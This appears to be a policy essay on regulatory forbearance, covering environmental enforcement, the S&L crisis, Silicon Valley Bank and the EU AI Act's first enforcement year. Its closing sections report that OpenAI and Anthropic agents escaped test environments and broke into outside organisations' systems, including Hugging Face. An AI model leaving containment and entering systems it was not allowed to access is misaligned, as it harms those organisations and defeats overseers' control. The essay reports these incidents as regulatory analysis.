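Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether firms that disclosed violations policed themselves better. They found that regulators shifted inspections away from plants that had reported themselves, and that these plants went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that they deserved the lighter scrutiny. However, firms choose whether to disclose, so some may have been planning to improve anyway. Comparing them with similar plants reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

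A firm has little reason to report a violation that it expects no one else to find. In an earlier article, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that plants that had recently faced enforcement measures were more likely to disclose violations. This matters for the December 2025 memo, in which Pritzlaff promotes self-reporting while asking staff to try informal measures first. It also matters wherever regulators depend on firms to report their own failures, as with AI developers' incident reports.

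### Citizen suits

Congress also let people affected by pollution enforce the law by suing the polluter directly in federal court. It did not want to leave enforcement to the executive branch alone, according to SEJ's *Trump DOJ Bids To Block Public From Suing To Enforce Environmental Laws* (2026).

Under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, a citizen must usually give the EPA, the state and the polluter 60 days' notice before suing. This gives the polluter time to comply and the government time to act. If the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violation in court, the citizen cannot bring a separate suit. If the citizen wins, the court can order the polluter to stop and can impose penalties, which generally go to the US Treasury. The court can also make the polluter pay the citizen's legal costs.

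The EPA's forbearance therefore does not protect a firm completely. A factory that skipped its water tests in 2020 was still breaking the law, and the EPA's policy did not stop its neighbours from suing. But the missing results made suing harder, because citizens often rely on a factory's own figures to prove that it exceeded its limits. An exemption protects a firm more. If the president has validly exempted a coal plant from a mercury limit, its neighbours can't sue it for exceeding that limit and have to challenge the exemption instead.

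Officials who want to be lenient have a reason to restrict citizen suits. Pritzlaff told staff to act swiftly against "abusive litigation tactics" in these suits. Firms have sometimes complained that citizens sue over minor paperwork violations or to change policy, and private plaintiffs have no duty to weigh the burden of enforcement on the public, as an agency should. But if the government could end any suit it disliked, citizens could enforce the law only when officials agreed, which would defeat the purpose of letting them sue.

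The Trump administration tried to have one such suit dismissed in 2026. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, had sued SpaceXAI, alleging that the company's smokestacks violated the Clean Air Act. In October a judge ruled against the administration, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026). The judge ruled on the government's power to end the case and did not decide whether SpaceXAI had broken the law.

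## Forbearance toward failing savings and loans and banks

When US regulators left insolvent savings and loan associations open in the 1980s, no one was in the position of a polluter's neighbours, who can sue when the EPA does not act. Depositors had little reason to complain because the government had insured their money, and taxpayers did not yet know that they would have to pay.

A savings and loan association (S&L) takes in savings and lends them to home buyers. Savers can withdraw their money at short notice, but before the 1980s nearly all mortgages ran for decades at a fixed rate. An S&L that had lent at 8 per cent made money while it paid savers 5 per cent. When market rates rose above 10 per cent, it had to pay savers more or lose them, while its old mortgages still earned 8 per cent. The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982.

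High interest rates also made old mortgages worth less. A buyer might pay only $80,000 for a $100,000 loan at 8 per cent, but the S&L still owed its savers $100,000. A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes, and a bank is insolvent if its capital falls below zero. By the end of 1982, 415 S&Ls with $220 billion in assets were insolvent if intangible assets are not counted. This figure comes from *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter in a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

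The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated S&Ls and controlled the separate fund that insured their deposits. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, four times what the fund held. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public by closing many of them. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell.

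This belief was reasonable at the time. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted in *Thrift Industry* (1987) that interest rates tend to move in cycles and that falling rates are the best cure for losses caused by high ones.

### How regulators kept insolvent S&Ls open

The Bank Board started by lowering the minimum capital requirement from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 4 per cent in November 1980 and to 3 per cent in January 1982. S&Ls less than 20 years old could hold even less. The owners of a new S&L could put in $2 million and have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of the first year.

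The Bank Board also let S&Ls report more capital than they had. If an S&L sold a mortgage at a loss because rates had risen, it could spread the loss over ten years and list the unrecorded part as an asset. It could count a rise in the value of its offices as capital. A weak S&L could also issue certificates to the insurance fund in exchange for the fund's promissory notes, and the Bank Board counted the certificates as capital.

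These measures greatly raised the capital that S&Ls reported. GAO examined the 222 S&Ls that were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules in December 1982. Their capital was 1.2 per cent of their assets under the Bank Board's rules, but minus 3.4 per cent under ordinary rules and minus 7.5 per cent without intangible assets.

Finally, the Bank Board left S&Ls open even when they failed to meet its weakened capital requirements. In February 1987 it announced that it was "unlikely to take administrative action to enforce the minimum capital requirements" against well-managed S&Ls whose problems came from a depressed regional economy. By then, 445 S&Ls were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules and nearly 600 others were barely solvent.

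Only this last measure clearly fits the definition of forbearance. Lowering the minimum for everyone changed the rule, and the accounting measures concealed breaches of it. The accounting measures also delayed enforcement, because the Bank Board based its enforcement on reported capital and could not act until an S&L was insolvent even on the inflated figures.

By 1987 the Bank Board's insurance fund owed $3 billion to $7 billion more than it owned, so the Board could not afford to close the S&Ls that were still failing. GAO concluded that forbearance might have become necessary. Like the environmental agency whose only lawyer has a two-year backlog, the Board lacked the resources to enforce its rules, although its earlier leniency had helped to create the shortage.

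The Bank Board was also poorly equipped to monitor the S&Ls it spared. In 1984 its examiners earned $24,775 on average, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and S&Ls hired away the experienced ones. Until 1984 the Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers. When the regional office that covered Texas moved from Arkansas to Dallas in 1983, examinations in the region fell by a third.

Federal laws passed in 1980 and 1982 allowed S&Ls to make much riskier loans, including loans to property developers for the full appraised value of a project. Some states went further and let S&Ls invest in property directly. Between 1982 and 1985 the industry's assets grew by 56 per cent, more than twice as fast as banks' assets.

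### Why the owner of an insolvent S&L gambles

Suppose an S&L has mortgages worth $95 million and owes its depositors $100 million. If the regulator closes it today, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays the missing $5 million.

If the regulator leaves the S&L open, the owners can sell $40 million of the mortgages and lend the money to the developer of a shopping centre. The project has a one-in-four chance of success, in which case the loan and the S&L's share of the profits are worth $60 million. Otherwise the S&L recovers only $20 million. On average it gets back $30 million of the $40 million it lent, so this is a bad investment. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars and exclude interest.

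| | Closed today | Project succeeds (25%) | Project fails (75%) | Average if left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 95 | 115 | 75 | 85 |
| Owed to depositors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 15 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Insurer pays | 5 | 0 | 25 | 18.75 |

If A is the value of the assets and D the deposits, the owners receive A − D when it is positive and nothing otherwise. The insurer pays D − A when that is positive. The owners therefore keep any asset value above $100 million but bear none of the loss below it. The gamble is worth $3.75 million to them, although it destroys $10 million of value on average and raises the insurer's expected payout from $5 million to $18.75 million.

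A healthy S&L would refuse the same project because its owners have capital at stake and would absorb losses first. If its assets are $115 million, the owners have $15 million of their own at stake. If they gamble, they end up with $35 million a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $8.75 million.

This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. The economist Edward Kane called S&Ls that stayed open while insolvent "zombies". The threat of closure does little to deter their owners, whose shares are already worthless, so the penalty F in the deterrence condition is close to zero. Scholz's repeated game breaks down for the same reason.

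Kane thought regulators had a similar incentive. In *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess?*, he and Min-Teh Yu argued that the insurance fund's failure to record its growing losses protected the careers and reputations of its top officials. An official who closed an S&L had to report a loss at once, but one who waited might leave the loss to a successor.

Deposit insurance also helped S&Ls raise more money to gamble with. Insured savers did not need to ask whether an S&L was sound, so it could attract deposits from across the country by offering a higher interest rate. Empire Savings and Loan in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983 and failed in March 1984.

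Sound competitors had to match these rates. In the late 1980s even well-capitalised banks and S&Ls in Texas paid an estimated half a percentage point more for deposits than they otherwise would have, or an extra $500,000 a year on $100 million of deposits. Banks also relaxed their lending standards to keep customers whom S&Ls were trying to attract. Forbearance toward insolvent S&Ls thus pressured other lenders to take more risk, even though the regulator had offered them no leniency.

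Moral hazard was only part of the cause. Deposit insurance began in the 1930s, but few banks failed between then and the 1980s. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* (1997) concluded that moral hazard mattered more at S&Ls than at banks, mainly because regulators left so many S&Ls open for long periods with little or no capital. Many S&L managers also had no experience of commercial lending, and some were dishonest. The agency that cleaned up the industry reported in 1992 that possible crimes by insiders had contributed to a third of the failures it handled.

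### What the delay cost

The Bank Board was right that interest rates would fall. By 1986 the economy had recovered and most S&Ls were profitable. But of the 222 S&Ls that were insolvent in December 1982, only 65 had become solvent by September 1986, while 80 were still insolvent and 77 had closed, merged or reorganised. GAO counted 25 as fully recovered, meaning they were profitable and had capital above 3 per cent of assets.

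The weak S&Ls that were still solvent in 1982 did better. Of 916 with capital below 3 per cent, 280 had risen above that level by 1986 and 186 had become insolvent. But by then the remaining problem was bad loans, which falling interest rates would not fix.

From 1986 to 1995 the government closed or otherwise dealt with 1,043 failed S&Ls with $519 billion in assets. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry the rest. Other estimates went as high as $500 billion, partly because some included decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut left this interest out, just as the price of a house leaves out the interest on its mortgage. According to Econlib, the direct cost to taxpayers was still $124 billion at the end of 2004.

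Forbearance accounted for only part of this cost, because the S&Ls already had large losses when they became insolvent. To separate those losses from the cost of forbearance, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepared a staff memorandum, *The Cost of Forbearance During the Thrift Crisis* (1991). It covered 1,130 S&Ls that the government had dealt with since 1980 or expected to deal with in 1991. On average, they had been insolvent for 38 months before the government acted.

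The CBO put the cost of dealing with these S&Ls at $127 billion in 1990 dollars. It estimated with a statistical model that the government would have paid $61 billion if it had acted as soon as each one became insolvent, so delay added $66 billion, just over half the total.

Brian Olasov objected that the CBO had relied on the S&Ls' book values, which hid existing losses. If so, the CBO would have blamed delay for losses that came before it. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study, replied that the model had estimated market values to avoid this mistake. The CBO also allowed for about 345 S&Ls that had been insolvent at some point in the 1980s but were solvent in 1991. It expected 70 per cent of them to fail eventually, and counting the likely survivors reduced its estimate by only $1.5 billion.

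The $61 billion estimate depends on assuming prompt closures that never happened, and the government might have got lower prices if it had tried to sell the assets of hundreds of S&Ls at once. The insurance fund also could not have paid for prompt closures without money from Congress. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the higher deposit rates that healthy banks and S&Ls paid because of the delay. The exact loss from delay is therefore uncertain, but it was probably in the tens of billions of dollars.

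Kane and Yu estimated the cost of delay from 1985 to 1989 and found that it rose on average but not every year. An official who looked only at a year when it did not rise could have concluded that waiting was working.

### Farm banks, savings banks and foreign debt

Defenders of forbearance point to the small banks that served American farmers. In the early 1980s, farm incomes and land prices collapsed, and many borrowers could not repay their loans. In 1986, bank regulators agreed not to enforce the minimum capital requirement against certain banks with large shares of farm or energy loans.

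A bank qualified only if its capital was still at least 4 per cent of its assets and its troubles came from the economy rather than bad management. It also had to submit a plan to restore its capital within seven years and report its progress every year. The regulators refused to let banks postpone recording their losses, a practice they called "accounting gimmicks", so they could see how far below the minimum each bank was.

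Only 52 banks had joined the programme by the end of 1986. Under pressure from Congress and the industry, the regulators dropped the 4 per cent floor in mid-1987 and opened the programme to any bank whose problems were mainly beyond its managers' control. Of the 301 banks that eventually took part, 201 were operating independently one year after leaving the programme, 35 had merged without the FDIC's help and 65 had failed, according to the FDIC.

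There is no comparable group of banks from which to judge how many would have survived without the programme. The failure rate of 22 per cent looks good for troubled banks, but the regulators had chosen banks they thought would recover, and the farm economy then improved. *Other Resolution Alternatives*, an FDIC guide to dealing with failing banks, describes most of the participants as insolvent or nearly so, which is hard to reconcile with the original 4 per cent floor. The banks were also small, averaging $43 million in assets, so a mistake would have cost the insurer little.

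In 1987 Congress overrode regulators' objections and let small farm banks spread their loan losses over seven years. Only 33 banks used this programme and no other, and four of them failed. That record doesn't indicate that deferring losses is always disastrous, but 33 banks are too few to prove much.

Savings banks offer a better comparison. They also held old fixed-rate mortgages, but the FDIC insured them. The FDIC gave 29 of them the same kind of paper capital that the Bank Board gave S&Ls. It helped only banks whose losses did not come from mismanagement, required a business plan from each, and monitored them constantly. Twenty-two needed no further help, and the other seven cost the FDIC about $480 million. The national commission on the S&L crisis attributed the better result partly to limits on growth and fewer accounting tricks. The FDIC also had enough money to close the banks that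 could not be saved.

Regulators were also lenient toward some of the largest US banks, which had lent heavily to developing countries. Many of those countries could not repay after Mexico ran into trouble in 1982. According to Federal Reserve History's *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*, regulators let the banks delay recording the full losses because they believed the banks would otherwise have been deemed insolvent. By 1987 the banks had earned enough to start setting aside large reserves for the bad loans.

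This is the strongest case for forbearance if judged by the stakes, since closing several of the country's largest banks at once could have caused a financial crisis. The banks' other business was still profitable, so their owners had something to lose, which may have discouraged a last gamble. But the case offers little guidance on how regulators should treat an ordinary bank. Forbearance also did harm that does not appear in the banks' accounts. While creditors and debtor governments put off a lasting solution, Latin America went through a "lost decade" of high unemployment and falling incomes.

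### Winstar and the price of a broken promise

The Bank Board sometimes promised leniency in return for help. When it lacked the cash to close an insolvent S&L, it encouraged a healthy S&L to take over the failed one. For example, the buyer might acquire $100,000 of deposits and a $100,000 mortgage that was worth only $80,000. It could record the $20,000 difference as an asset called goodwill and count it toward its required capital.

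From July 1982 the buyer could write off this goodwill over as long as 40 years, or $500 a year. It could also record the $20,000 difference between the mortgage's market price and its face value as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. Taking over an insolvent S&L added $1,500 a year to the buyer's reported profit for the first ten years. Between June 1982 and December 1983 the industry's goodwill rose from $7.9 billion to $22 billion, two-thirds of the capital S&Ls reported.

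In 1989 Congress abolished the insurance fund and the Bank Board and ordered S&Ls to stop counting this goodwill within five years. Many buyers fell below the capital minimum, and regulators closed some of them. The buyers sued for breach of contract, and three of their cases reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). One of the three buyers, Glendale Federal, had merged in 1981 with a Florida S&L that owed over $700 million more than its assets were worth.

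The government argued that a regulator cannot bind Congress by promising that the law will never change. The Court ruled for the S&Ls by seven votes to two. In the main opinion, Justice David Souter accepted that Congress was free to change the capital rules, but he read the contracts as a promise that the government would bear the cost if it did. The government therefore owed damages.

By July 2000, 141 buyers had sued the government. According to Curry and Shibut, courts had awarded $983 million in six cases that the government had not yet paid, almost all of it to Glendale. In 2001 an appeals court set aside Glendale's $909 million award while more than 100 similar cases were still pending (Citron, 2001, *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis*).

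The S&Ls had a much stronger claim than the cannabis sellers who relied on the Justice Department's memos, because they had taken on other institutions' debts and saved the insurance fund money. After *Winstar*, the government could still withdraw its leniency, but it might owe damages for doing so. A regulator that promises forbearance to avoid spending money now may therefore leave the expense to a future budget.

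### Prompt corrective action

In 1991 Congress tried to stop regulators from delaying action on failing banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act introduced prompt corrective action, a set of steps regulators must take as a bank's capital falls. The table gives the thresholds for capital as a share of total assets. Banks must also meet other ratios that give more weight to risky assets.

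| Category | Capital | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to under 5% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 3% | Regulators must take stronger steps, such as making the bank sell shares, merge or replace its managers |
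| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, leaving out intangible assets | Regulators must normally take control of the bank within 90 days |

The steps resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, except that regulators move up at set numerical thresholds. Regulators can still choose among the stronger steps, and they can postpone a takeover if they document why another course would protect the insurer better.

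The last threshold is above zero so that regulators can close a bank while it still has some capital. A bank with assets of $102 million and deposits of $100 million has capital just under 2 per cent. If regulators close it at that point and the figures are accurate, the insurer should lose little. The owners also still have some money at stake, so they have less reason to gamble than the owners of the insolvent S&L did.

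But the figures are often out of date. A bank records many losses only after its borrowers stop paying, by which time its real capital may be gone. In 2011, after the global financial crisis, Congress's auditors concluded that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund, and they recommended adding other warning signs. Anyone who wants to build automatic triggers into AI rules would also have to find a measure that changes early enough.

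### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California served technology start-ups. Between 2019 and 2021 its parent company's assets tripled to more than $210 billion as clients deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds with low fixed rates. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, as the S&Ls' mortgages had 40 years earlier.

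On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day regulators closed the bank. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had a reason to run that most S&L depositors had lacked.

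Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had known of serious problems for more than a year. According to the Fed's own review, published in April 2023 by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices that a bank must correct a weakness) when it failed. Similar banks had about a third as many.

In late 2021 supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to correct weaknesses in how it prepared for sudden withdrawals. In August 2022 they lowered its governance rating, and that November they criticised how it modelled the risk from changing interest rates. They planned to lower its rating for that risk, but the bank failed first. They had also begun drafting an informal enforcement agreement in 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed.

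SVB was well capitalised on paper until the week it failed, so capital rules did not force supervisors to act sooner. Accounting rules let a bank keep bonds on its books at their original cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. At the end of 2022, SVB's unrecorded losses on such bonds came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as its $16 billion of capital. The trigger for mandatory action depended on reported capital, as the Bank Board's enforcement had in the 1980s.

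SVB was only partly a case of forbearance. Supervisors knew about many of the weaknesses and had the power to respond more forcefully. But Barr's review found that they did not fully understand how vulnerable the bank was, and that they spent too long gathering evidence and seeking agreement among themselves. Such delay differs from deliberately tolerating a breach. The bank also had not broken the most important rule, the capital minimum.

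Barr also blamed a shift in the Fed's culture that made supervisors less assertive, as well as the looser rules that followed a 2018 law. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, questioned the limited scope of the review and called for an independent review. She and Barr drew different lessons from the failure, and her view became more influential when she took over his supervisory role in June 2025.

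### Changes in bank supervision since 2025

Under Bowman, the Fed told examiners in late 2025 to concentrate on material financial risks and not to be distracted by procedures and paperwork. Two other federal regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed in October 2025 to limit their supervisory findings mainly to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The Fed also planned to cut its supervision and regulation staff in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

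Supporters of this approach can cite SVB. Few of its 31 open findings concerned interest-rate risk, the main cause of its failure. Examiners with fewer minor matters to pursue might have pressed harder on that risk. This argument resembles Scholz's case for letting technical violations pass at a carefully run building site.

Another change would have made the Fed more lenient toward SVB. The Fed rates large banking groups on their capital, liquidity (their ability to meet withdrawals) and governance. Until recently, a group with a deficient rating in any of these lost its "well managed" status, which restricted its ability to expand. In November 2025 the Fed decided that a group could keep this status with one deficient rating, unless that rating was the lowest grade. In August 2022, seven months before it failed, SVB's parent had only one deficient rating, for governance, so it would have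 remained "well managed" under the new rule.

Barr, who was still a Fed governor, opposed the change and warned that weaker supervision would let risks build up unseen. The new approach depends on examiners recognising early which weaknesses are material. At SVB, examiners rated liquidity as acceptable in August 2022, although nine months earlier they had found serious faults in how the bank managed it.

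## The EU AI Act's year without enforcement powers and what followed

Between 2 August 2025 and 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, but the European Commission could not yet fine them or compel them to hand over documents. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, by contrast, had the power to press Silicon Valley Bank harder before it failed.

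### The duties and the timetable

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies build chatbots, agents and other products on it. The EU first planned to regulate only the applications of AI. It added the underlying models after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, as Bertuzzi (2026) recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, share information with the authorities and with firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Extra duties apply to the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks". According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these are risks of large-scale harm, such as those from biological weapons, cyberattacks,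 mass manipulation or AI that escapes human control. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing such a model. It must also test and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not.

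These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's news service. Until then, a company that released one model in March 2025 and another in March 2026 has to comply only for the newer one. The extra time matters less for frontier AI developers, which release new models every few months.

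### Which delays count as forbearance

The year without enforcement powers was a grace period whose length lawmakers fixed in the Act, and the AI Office could not have shortened it. The duties already applied, so a provider that ignored them was breaking the law, and the Office might well have known. But the Office's inaction was not forbearance, because forbearance requires the power to act, which the Office lacked.

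The extra time for older models is also a grace period, but in this case the duties have not started, so no provider can be in breach yet.

The Act's main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Legislators made this decision and it applies to everyone, though critics may call it lenient. The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

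Only the AI Office's approach since 2 August 2026 is discretionary. The AI Office called compliance dialogues, which are informal technical talks about how a provider meets its duties, "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission's page of answers for companies. It expected to continue the talks after August and possibly intensify them, and it reserved its formal powers for when they "are not sufficient".

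This is enforcement discretion, and it becomes forbearance only if the AI Office learns of a breach in these talks and allows it to continue. A provider that uses the talks to fix a gap in its risk assessment has complied late.

The grace year seems to have produced uneven compliance. Most of the relevant providers signed the code, and the AI Office received information and held talks with them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, called supervision in this period "very cooperative". But many developers published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

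The deterrence condition predicts weak compliance with a duty that carried no penalty yet. But some of the missing summaries may have been for older models, and there is no comparison group of companies that faced fines from the start.

Without formal powers, European officials also depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. In June 2026 Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model, and the two sides then had to negotiate terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. By 10 September the agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the companies to cooperate, but there is no public evidence that the Commission compelled them.

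### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had a range of sanctions much like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Reported use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Hold informal technical talks | Since 2025 |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies |
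| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, with access that can include its source code | None |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. He gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for withholding information or refusing access to a model. Cornelißen instead puts these failures under the ordinary 3 per cent ceiling, which matches the wording of Article 101.

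The Commission can also settle a case. Before it demands access to a model or orders a measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it sees no need for further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can promise to change its conduct and the case ends without a finding that it broke the law. Such a settlement could let a past breach go unpunished, but the Commission would get commitments it can enforce, unlike an informal assurance given in a compliance dialogue.

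Companies that signed the code of practice can expect more trust from the Commission, while those that did not can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. This gives a company a reason to sign, much as being in Harrington's watched group gives a factory a reason to pass its next inspection. The comparison holds only if the AI Office judges signatories by their record and withdraws its trust from those that break their promises.

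The AI Office has few people for this work. In June 2026 it employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to an answer to a member of the European Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, but competition with private companies makes it hard to recruit experts.

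With so few staff, the AI Office has to choose which risks to examine first. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that he hoped it would not waste its energy on "niche concerns". Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, by contrast urged the Commission not to spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights.

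American pressure may also influence the Commission's choices. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests, as it had when the Commission tried to fine Google under another digital law. A slow investigation could therefore reflect a shortage of staff, diplomatic caution or a difficult legal question.

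### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler. The news broke on 26 August, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Some later reports instead give the date as 1 September, when a Commission press briefing confirmed the requests, as TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes.

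The requests most likely went to more than 30 companies in total, with a smaller group having to answer the safety questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they trained their models. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, while some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security. Mätzler likewise reports additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

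Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

The choice of recipients suggests that the AI Office was rewarding cooperation. Virkkunen said that not every provider had received a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. On copyright, it had sent formal demands to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions.

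The demand was still mild, and the AI Office called it a "simple request for information". According to Euractiv, the Commission has to send a second request before it can fine a company for not replying. A misleading answer is riskier, because the Commission can fine a provider for that too.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three organisations. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

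The Commission at first described its contact with the two companies as a conversation. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was in close touch with both and that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". He said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but did not say whether either company had received a formal request. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

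On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers about models that had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews.

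A spokesperson has since confirmed only that the Commission sent requests to both companies and was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 4 December Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and might open them that month or in January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. As of 6 December it had announced no formal proceedings and had not found that either company broke the law.

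Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the incidents. It exempts research, and both incidents happened while the companies were testing their models. On this view, a provider's duties under the Act concern the models it puts on the market, and an accident during testing falls under other laws, such as those against hacking.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg answered that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then examine how well the company managed its model's risks, with the accident as evidence that it managed them badly.

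The text of the Act partly supports each side. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development "prior to" a model's release, which supports the lawyers. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a real company has affected the real world, although the drafters probably had planned trials in mind. The duty to notify the Commission of a model still in development also suggests that a provider's obligations can begin before release. The exemption would be harder to invoke if the model under test was already on sale.

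It is also uncertain whether the Commission can fine a company for something it did during the grace year, even though the duties on newer models already applied. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, before the Commission's powers began on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company still had poor containment or an inadequate risk assessment after that date.

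OpenAI's reporting of another incident may be easier to judge. On 5 September the company publicly confirmed that its agents had misused an outside website, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI's leadership had known about the misuse for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly, according to press reports that Cornelißen cites, but Regnier refused to say when the report arrived. The Commission, which has the date, can tell whether OpenAI reported late, but outsiders cannot.

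### Whether a complainant can make the Commission act

Outsiders can report a suspected breach, but they probably cannot force the Commission to pursue it. The AI Office has opened three reporting channels. Employees and others who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a model can report its provider. Anyone can use a complaint tool, which covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot sold by the company that made its model. The complaint tool does not cover the duties that apply to the models themselves.

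If an agent entered an organisation's computers during a test, that organisation does not fit easily into any of these groups unless it also builds products on the model. It could still write to the Commission, but the Commission mentions no right to a decision when it describes the three channels, even for people who use them correctly.

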